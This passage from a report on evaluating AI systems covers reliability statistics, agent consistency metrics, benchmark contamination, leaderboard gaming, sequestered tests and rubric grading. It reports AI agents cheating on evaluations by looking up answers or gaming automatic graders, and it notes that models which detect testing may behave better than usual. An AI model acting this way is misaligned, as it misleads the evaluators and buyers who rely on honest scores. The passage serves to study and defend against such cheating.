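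Defence testers already use mixed models for this. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, based on work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a radar on an unmanned aircraft that must locate ships to within 250 metres. The test lasts six days, and measurements from the same day resemble each other because sea and weather conditions are better on some days than others. A mixed model estimates the effect of each day separately, which lets the testers generalise beyond those six days. The agency would treat each event as the radar testers treat each day.

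### Failures too rare to see

An average says little about the failures an insurer fears most. Suppose the assistant summarises 300 files and never leaves out an injury. If the true rate of such omissions is *p*, the chance of 300 clean summaries is (1 − *p*)^300. The largest rate that would still produce so clean a result at least 5% of the time comes from setting

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

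For 300 files, that upper bound is 1%, so even after a perfect test the insurer can't rule out 500 bad summaries a year. With one omission, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%.

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or five files a year, takes about 30,000 clean runs. They have to be on different files, because 300 runs on one file are evidence only about that file. At five minutes each, checking 30,000 summaries would take 2,500 hours, and any omission the checkers overlook makes the assistant look more reliable than it is. The assistant's true rate would need to be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the assistant would get through 30,000 files without an omission only 5% of the time, and even at 1 in 100,000 it would fail about one time in four.

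Some industries set targets too strict to confirm by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same formula, confirming this would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also analyse the design, listing the ways it could fail and estimating the chance of each, but a buyer can't do this for a language model.

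The insurer could instead add a safeguard, such as a second model that searches each file for injuries missing from the summary. If the assistant omits an injury in 1% of files and the checker misses 5% of those omissions, 0.05% of files would still have an undetected omission, or 25 a year. This assumes that the checker is no more likely to miss an injury that the assistant also missed. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so the insurer would have to test the two models together.

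The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the test files are a random sample of the files in actual use. If all 300 test files were typed and a fifth of real files are handwritten, the assistant could make no errors in the test and still fail on every handwritten file, 10,000 a year. A random sample of 300 would include only about 60 handwritten files, so even if the assistant handled them all correctly, the bound on its failure rate for handwritten files would be about 5%.

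An insurer may reasonably test a higher share of difficult files than it normally sees, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 150 of the 300 test files are disputed claims, though only 5% of real claims are, and the assistant fails on 6 of the disputed files and none of the others. The raw failure rate is 2%. Weighted by actual use, the rate is 0.2%, because the assistant fails on 4% of disputed claims and those are 5% of the work. But the 150 clean results on ordinary files are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 2% on those files. Since ordinary files make up 95% of the work, most of the insurer's remaining uncertainty is about them.

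Pan and colleagues conclude that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The evidence applies to the exact configuration tested, so a new prompt or model version requires retesting whatever the change affects. An adversary can also plant documents written to mislead the agency's assistant. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary reports may occur every time someone tries to cause it, and no random sample of past reports would show this.

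### Two agents that both score 70%

Two agents that settle claims could each get 70% right in different ways. One always fails on the same 30% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of success on every task. An evaluator who runs each task only once can't distinguish them.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity they call outcome consistency. They run each task several times, find the fraction of successes *p̂*, calculate

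(2*p̂* − 1)²,

and average the result over all tasks. The value is 1 if a task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1. The erratic agent's true value is (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a task is 0.7^5, or 17%.

With only five runs per task, however, the erratic agent would be expected to score about 0.33, because small samples often look more uniform than the process behind them. Even an agent that succeeds exactly half the time would score 0.2 on average, instead of 0. To estimate the true score from five runs, an evaluator can multiply the shortfall from 1 by 5/4 and subtract the result from 1. For the erratic agent, the shortfall of about 0.67 becomes 0.84, which gives 0.16 again.

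The difference matters most if the insurer wants to automate the work. If the steady agent's failures are all handwritten claims, the insurer can send those to its staff and let the agent settle the other 35,000 a year. The erratic agent would make about 15,000 wrong decisions, with no common feature to identify them. It might also give different answers to two customers with identical claims. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five, which exposes the company to complaints and perhaps legal liability.

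When the agent only assists, an erratic suggestion is mostly a nuisance, as long as the reviewer can see the mistake, as a programmer can by running the suggested code.

For this reason, Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same research group, recommends two changes to NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks. It says evaluators should treat several runs per task as a basic requirement rather than an option, and should state whether their claims about an agent apply to automation or to work that a person reviews.

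Consistency isn't always an advantage, though. The insurer can use the steady agent's failures to predict future ones only if they have something recognisable in common, since next year's claims will differ from those in the test. On yes-or-no decisions, running the erratic agent five times and taking the majority answer raises its success rate from 70% to 84%, while the steady agent stays at 70%. An examiner would also find the erratic agent more worrying on a dangerous task, because it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts on any task, including those the steady agent can never do.

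### Twelve measures of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues group into four dimensions. They tested agents on GAIA, 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the current scores for the 15 agents. On every metric, 1 is best:

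| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Types of action | Same mix of steps | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Same sequence of steps | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
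| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Overall accuracy of the stated confidence | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | Mildness of the violations that do occur | 0.39–0.88 |

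Agents chose similar kinds of steps from run to run but varied their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Agents performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but less well when instructions were reworded. The newest models broke fewer rules. In the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. When agents broke a rule, the results were often serious. Nine of the 15 agents had harm scores below 0.5, meaning their average violation was worse than "medium" on the researchers' scale.

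The predictability results matter most for an insurer that hopes to pass doubtful cases to its staff. Recent models are better calibrated, so an agent that reports 80% confidence is right closer to 80% of the time. But to sort cases, the agent must also be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination measures the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with 80.0% accuracy, scores 0.54. On the airline tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 reported confidence that was even modestly useful for deciding which results to trust.

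The finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy rests on an overall score in which Rabanser and colleagues give consistency, predictability and robustness equal weight. On the tracker, this score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The two scales are hard to compare because robustness was already high for weak models, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. The contrast is much smaller when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, which falls by 58% for reliability and 70% for accuracy between the least and the most reliable agent. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. The evidence that reliability lags is firmer on GAIA alone, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

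The tracker's newest models date from April and May 2026. It is unknown whether reliability still lags in models released since then, so a buyer would have to measure it.

Some of the individual metrics also have weaknesses:

- **Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy.** An agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81, because there are too few failures for its results to vary much. An agent that nearly always fails also scores well, and the least accurate one on the tracker gets 0.80.
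- **Prompt robustness compares only averages.** An agent that solves one half of the tasks in the original wording and the other half in the new wording would get a perfect score. The agent with the highest prompt robustness, 0.96, has the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55.
- **The fault test may be mild.** The software injects a fault into 20% of calls to tools, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in an error that the agent has to handle.

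The small number of airline tasks adds sampling error. A single-run score of 80% on 26 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points, and repeated runs remove only part of that error. The researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these results suggest.

Rabanser and colleagues answer two broader objections. The first is that reliability is redundant, because a model that is always right is also perfectly reliable. They reply that current models are far from always right, and that agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. The second is that some uses, such as brainstorming, call for varied answers. They agree, and suggest that users drop or reweight the metrics that don't suit their use. The insurer might do best to ignore the overall score and require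 good discrimination before relying on an agent to flag its own doubtful cases.

The scores have already needed correction. Four outside readers noticed that the original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task with both successes and failures, so a task with four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. The Princeton researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers. One file the agents could open contained the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the test. The researchers fixed these leaks for the final version of their results.

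## Public tests, secret tests and access to the model

Some agents found GAIA's answers online because GAIA is a public test. Publishing a test lets anyone check its questions, repeat its results and point out its mistakes, but it also shortens the test's useful life. The answers leak into training data (contamination), the best models' scores bunch together near the top (saturation), and companies whose sales depend on the score start working to raise it. An insurer that sees a high score on a well-known benchmark has to ask whether any of this has happened.

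### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination happens. It has 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from SWE-bench, which draws on 12 open-source projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. The descriptions and the human programmers' fixes are on the public internet, where model developers collect training data.

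In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about every task, over 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the task description, and Gemini could do so given only a task's ID.

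The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many, or how far this raised their scores. One hint is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because the hidden tests required details missing from the description. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a feature that it remembered from the project's later release notes.

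OpenAI also found many faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 82 of them (59.4%) to be seriously flawed. Some hidden tests, for example, accepted only a function name that the task description never mentioned. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model could hardly score above 84% without prior knowledge of the benchmark or lucky guesses. The best score had already reached 80.9%. At that level, a lead of two or three points may only show that one model has memorized more of the answers.

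OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Within eight months, leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. A review by AI agents and a researcher put the share at 27.4%, and a panel of software engineers put it at 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

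If the engineers are right, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed broken ones amounting to at least 14% of the total. Tests that accept incomplete repairs could account for about 9 of those 14 points. For the other 5, the model passed despite overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions, so it may have guessed well or already known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

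OpenAI competes on these scores, so it has an interest in which benchmarks the industry uses. Still, it published evidence against both its own model and its rivals' models.

### Agents that cheat during the test

An agent with tools can also find an answer while it is taking the test. CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating, which Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, divide into two types. In "solution contamination" the agent finds information that reveals the solution, for instance on the internet. In "grader gaming" it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded through solution contamination and 0.2% through grader gaming. The share of runs that succeeded by cheating was 0.3% on a set of security puzzles and 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity benchmark. A few tenths of a point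 is less than the sampling error of most tests, but nearly five points could change which of two models ranks higher.

Other evaluators have seen larger effects. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* reports that when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked agents from a website that hosts many benchmarks, the agents' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so any success had to come from cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

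CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and allows only approved websites in its cybersecurity tests. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends using language models to screen the records of each run and having people check what the models flag. But a test without internet access may understate what an agent could do in real use. If the insurer tests a claims-settling agent on closed claims, it has to remove the final settlement letter from every file the agent can open, so that the agent can't look up the answer.

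### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to each other, and to the maximum, that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a number. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, divide it by the gap's standard error to get *R*, and calculate

*S* = exp(−*R*²).

*S* is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and near 0 when the gap is large. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 had an *S* of at least 0.7. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that 14 of those 29 had an *S* of at least 0.9. Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated more often than those under two years old (54.5% versus 42.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

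The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they replace the number of test items with its square root. Suppose the top model scores 92% on 400 items and the fifth scores 88%. *S* is 0.84 (high saturation) if the 400 items are treated as 20, but 0.03 (low) if all 400 are counted. When the researchers used the full item counts for every benchmark, the ranking by saturation stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. Their method is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. A buyer with the item-by-item results could also distinguish between some models that count as equal under *S*.

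Once a test is saturated, developers may stop publishing their scores on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report it. A buyer comparing either model with one from a smaller company may find that the two have no published score in common.

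Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine saturation and contamination in one formula for how well an item separates the best models:

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the item's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function *φ* peaks when the two are equal, because an item that all models pass or all models fail cannot distinguish between them. The term *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the item has leaked or become a target, so an ideally difficult item with *z* = 0.8 keeps only a fifth of its value. As *c* rises, designers need harder items, which only scarce and expensive experts can write. A benchmark's maker also receives only part of the benefit it creates, so Esposito and Zhang conclude that private organisations will invest too little in good tests. The formula is an assumption, but the SWE-bench cases fit it well.

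A saturated test isn't always a problem for a buyer. If every candidate model comfortably passed a valid test of claims summaries, the insurer could buy the cheapest one.

### Score-chasing

Developers can raise a model's score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. The most thoroughly argued case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 27 private versions of Meta's models that were on the site shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in 2025. A company could test many versions and publish only the best one's rating.

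A company that picks the best of many ratings benefits from luck. Suppose it enters 27 identical models, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh's group tried this with two identical copies of one model, which received 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other companies' models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. By the usual formula for such ratings, that 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes.

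In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. It notes that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that the bias fades as new users vote on the published model. It puts the remaining boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena also objects to a simulation by Singh and colleagues that suggested gains of up to 100 points, because the researchers chose the spread of the models' abilities themselves. The simulation is weak evidence, and their paper reports its results inconsistently, with a gain of 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another.

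LMArena has the stronger argument about the part of the advantage that is pure luck. But a company that tests 27 versions also learns which one Arena voters like best, and that advantage doesn't fade. LMArena considers this a good thing because it helps companies find their best models. Whether it helps a buyer depends on how closely the voters' taste matches the buyer's needs. A claims handler who needs every injury listed, for example, may want something quite different. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data from the site and raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little gain on other tasks. LMArena replies that a language model, not human voters, graded that benchmark. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

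LMArena has promised to mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in, if the company tested more than ten versions at once. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score, including those of abandoned versions. Criticizing LMArena's first reaction, the blogger Simon Willison similarly complained that hidden scores reward gaming and deprive the public of useful information about how well companies are doing.

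*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Those scores together would have misled a buyer, because they didn't describe any single model.

Developers can report inflated scores without bad intentions. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) deals with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search. Most of the scores developers had reported were higher than the same model's median score across a range of reasonable instructions. A developer may simply have published the result from whichever instruction worked best.

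There is also evidence that the overall distortion is modest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that developers had optimised for and ten that they had not, and finds no statistically significant difference. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a distortion of a few points. But the result makes it unlikely that optimising for benchmarks explains most of the progress recorded on them, which should partly reassure a buyer who uses public scores only to draw up a shortlist.

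### NIST's sequestered tests

The usual remedy for contamination is a secret test. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of sequestered tests, in which NIST runs models in a closed environment on data their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). Organisations supply a suitable dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. Each organisation learns how leading models perform on its own data without having to run an evaluation, and each developer learns how its model compares with others under the same conditions.

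The programme is still very small. According to the road map (NIST, 2026), it started with three tests and results from a single model. All three tests involve analysing images: one concerns quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), one genomic data, and one events in public-safety video. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases but gives no dates. It plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's score and a measure of uncertainty.

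None of the initial tests would help either buyer choose an assistant. The insurer could offer its closed claims as a dataset, but it would have to hand over customers' medical notes, and in the early phases NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. The agency is worse off, because even the full plan covers only unclassified data. Developers also take part voluntarily, so one that expects a poor result can stay out. NIST's question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, warns against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

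Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test data were no more resistant to saturation than public ones, although only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private. This makes sense, since models that improve at a skill will eventually do well on any fixed test of it, even a secret one. The study also found that benchmarks written by experts lasted longer. If a company can submit many versions to a secret test and publish only the best result, it gains the same advantage as on Chatbot Arena.

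It also matters who has access to a secret test. When OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, it advertised the model's results on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI had paid another organisation to create the benchmark, that the two had agreed to keep this quiet until the release, and that only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the questions. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had no way to check.

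### What secrecy costs

Secrecy also hides a test's mistakes. Because OpenAI had the tasks, tests and reference solutions for the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, it could discover that about 30% of those tasks were broken. If NIST or an insurer wrote a secret test with as many faults, no outsider could notice. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping the live items secret while publishing the procedures for writing, checking and scoring them. NIST's guidance on cheating suggests that evaluators could also publish full records for a representative subset of tasks and hold back the rest.

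Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an outside evaluation is trustworthy only if it protects the private information of both the model's owner and the evaluator. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the owner wants to keep private and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. A privacy problem arises if these two sets overlap. Another arises if *P*ₑ, the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, overlaps with *R*ₘ, the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. When both overlaps exist, the problem is mutual.

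| | Wants to keep private | Requires from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The model's learned numbers (its weights), design, training methods and data, details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and guards what it learns |
| Evaluator | Test questions, methods and scoring rules | The exact version tested, a copy without safeguards, information about training, sometimes the model's internal workings |

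The owner doesn't usually need to see the test questions, but it will see them if it monitors the evaluator's activity for misuse. Most outside evaluators currently send their questions over the internet to a model on the owner's servers, so the owner could record every one. Some companies offer not to keep such data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that they kept this promise. For this reason, the designers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

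An owner that knows the test could also make the model behave differently during it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which installed software that recognised the conditions of the official emissions test and reduced emissions controls the rest of the time. An AI company wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when an outside test is taking place and controls the model throughout. Bucknall and colleagues show that companies have the opportunity and a motive to cheat, but they offer no case of a company that recorded an evaluator's secret questions and trained on them.

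The insurer has the same problem on a small scale. Its 200 closed claims are a secret test until it sends them to a hosted model. It can negotiate a contract that requires the developer to delete the data, or it can test a model with published weights on its own computers, where the developer can't see the claims. The agency has even more reason to run tests on its own computers, since its test reports may be classified.

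Bucknall and colleagues discuss three ways out:

- **A trusted intermediary** sees both the model and the test, and tells each side only what it needs to know. This takes no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control and everyone would have to trust the intermediary.
- **Cryptography** can prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A company could prove that the model it submitted for testing is the one it sells, for example. Existing proposals mostly protect the model's owner, and the researchers knew of no method that could prove that the owner had kept no record of the questions.
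- **Secure hardware** runs the model and the test together in a sealed part of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. An early demonstration worked only for benchmarks and still revealed the model's design to the evaluator.

In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work on such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data that its owners don't want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the research should allow rigorous tests even when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. The announcement describes planned research and reports no results. The more recent *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a design that combines secure hardware with a standard interface through which evaluators can study a model's internal signals without seeing its weights.

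Two arguments favour more openness. First, the public should be able to see how evaluators work in order to judge their quality. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling and suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, while tests in less sensitive fields could be more open. Second, developers know their models best and could help evaluators if they saw the methods, as Anthropic said after an outside group audited one of its models. The reply is that developers can share their knowledge without seeing the test, and that independence may be worth some duplicated work.

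Even if secure hardware worked perfectly, hiding the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer, the public would see neither. Readers of the published score would have to trust that the questions were sound and that the company was still selling the version that was tested. Open procedures and a verifiable version number are therefore important.

### Levels of access

An evaluator's access to the model limits what a test can show. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about it and from the time available. Their scheme can be condensed as follows:

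| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model's replies, sometimes with its written reasoning | Finding obvious weaknesses and abilities | Small |
| Reduced safeguards | A version without training to refuse, or with safety filters off | Telling refusal from inability | Misuse of an unguarded model |
| Some internal workings | The probability of each possible next word, some internal signals, further training on the evaluator's data | More precise estimates, and signs of hidden abilities | Rivals could work out the design |
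| Full internal workings | All internal signals, and free choice of how to train the model further | The most thorough search for hidden behaviour | Theft of the model itself |
| Company documents | Details of training data, internal test results and safeguards | Checking the company's own claims | Leaks of trade secrets and weak points |

Examiners most need a model with reduced safeguards when they are testing whether it could do serious harm. If the model doesn't answer dangerous questions, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are preventing it from answering. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguards.

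Access to a model's internal workings can make a test more precise as well as deeper. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a question with a probability of 70%. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can read off this figure directly, while one who can only send queries would have to ask 100 times to estimate it to within about 9 percentage points. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, gives another reason for deeper access: a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better than usual, so its replies alone are weak evidence.

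Documents help an evaluator interpret results, but their value depends on how detailed they are. OpenAI told METR, another outside evaluator, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR could have learned far more from the results themselves. Public reports also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' public reports on their chemical and biological tests with a recommended checklist, and finds that some items appear in none of the reports. The missing items include example questions, which companies may withhold to avoid spreading dangerous information or contaminating the test.

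Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels. AL1 consists of queries and minimal information, AL2 adds some internal workings and substantial information, and AL3 gives full internal workings and comprehensive information. The researchers count reduced safeguards as a form of query access. The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The researchers suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models far more capable than their predecessors.

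The code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they mostly find obvious problems.

### Why developers limit access

According to Charnock and colleagues, the main reasons for limiting evaluators' access are security, trade secrets and the demands on staff and release schedules. The security concern is realistic, since researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the word probabilities it returns. An evaluator with access to a model without safeguards could also misuse it or let it leak, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them.

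Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks. Companies can let evaluators study a model's internal signals through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on their own servers. They can also issue temporary accounts, record everything evaluators do, require confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. To save staff time, they can appoint one person to deal with evaluators and follow a common standard instead of negotiating each evaluation separately.

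These measures address the concern about documents better than the one about time. Supervising evaluators for 20 working days takes staff away from other work and may delay a release. The model may also change during those weeks, leaving the evaluators with thorough results on a version that nobody will use. A company could reduce this problem by letting evaluators prepare their tests on early versions and giving them a shorter period with the final one, as long as it tells them exactly what has changed.

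The measures also protect developers but do little for evaluators. A controlled interface on the company's servers that records every action exposes an evaluator's secret questions to the company. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators are in a poor position to object, because outside testing is mostly voluntary and a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to make the results useful. The distinction in its title is sound, because an evaluator with full access to a model's internal workings but only 20 test tasks still has the wide margin of error that comes with 20 tasks. Deeper access also doesn't correct for faulty tasks or for changes the company later makes to the model. A buyer can learn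 very little from an announcement that outsiders "had access" unless it also gives the version they tested, the safeguards that were on, the time they had, the number of tasks and the results.

Queries are enough for most of the insurer's purposes, because it wants to know how the assistant performs as sold, with its safeguards on. The insurer learns more by testing the assistant on company files that no developer has seen than by looking inside the model. A government examiner deciding whether the same model could help someone build a weapon needs more than queries.

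## Grading answers that have no single right form

In any test, someone has to decide whether each answer is good. An answer key is enough for grading arithmetic but not a legal memo. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, includes a question about who gets paid first when a car is subject to a repairer's lien, a registered mortgage and a later pledge. With an answer key, a grader could check the order of payment, but not whether the memo explains why the lien comes first or warns the client to check the registration documents. Two good memos might do both in entirely different words, and two good claims summaries can differ just as much. An intelligence assessment may give only a likelihood, such as a 70% chance of a coup within a year, which no single outcome can prove wrong.

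Evaluators can have experts read the answers, have experts write in advance what a good answer contains, or have a second language model, called a model judge, grade the answers. Many recent tests combine expert-written criteria with a model judge.

### Experts and rubrics

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on expert graders. Professionals from 44 occupations compared models' work on 220 office tasks with a human professional's. The work was unlabelled, but the experts could sometimes guess the source because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. With three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, testing one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

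A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Experts do much of their work when writing it, before any answers are graded. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 law and finance questions with 10 to 30 criteria each. Every criterion covers one thing that a grader can mark as present or absent, and carries a weight from −10 (a severe error) to 10 (essential). In *LexRubric*, an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria marked present, divided by the most points an answer could earn. Three legal experts worked on each *LexRubric* question, at $44 to $74 per expert per question, and the total for 872 questions was about $154,000. Scoring answers with the finished rubric cost only about $1.50 per question per expert.

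A rubric also shows where an answer is weak. Kimi K2.6, which had the highest overall score in *LexRubric*, earned 93% of the points for clarity and structure but only 69% of those for legal accuracy. A single total can hide such a gap. Suppose the insurer's rubric gives 10 points for naming every injury and 90 for all other details. A summary that omits an injury can still score 90%, so the insurer should fail any such summary, whatever its total.

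Rubrics help model judges too. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a judge's scores correlated with experts' grades at 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. Letting a model write the rubric saves money but loses some of this benefit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that judges become about 27% more accurate when expert criteria replace model-written ones. The system in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) generated rubrics that contained between 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria with the expected value, depending on the benchmark. Even an expert's rubric penalises only the errors its writer thought of, so an invented fact that no criterion covers may not lower an answer's score.

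### How closely judges agree with experts

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading. Two graders who each accept half the answers at random will agree 50% of the time, but if each accepts 90%, they will agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement of 84% gives a *κ* of 0.68 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked models' answers and agreed 84% of the time, with an average *κ* of 0.61.

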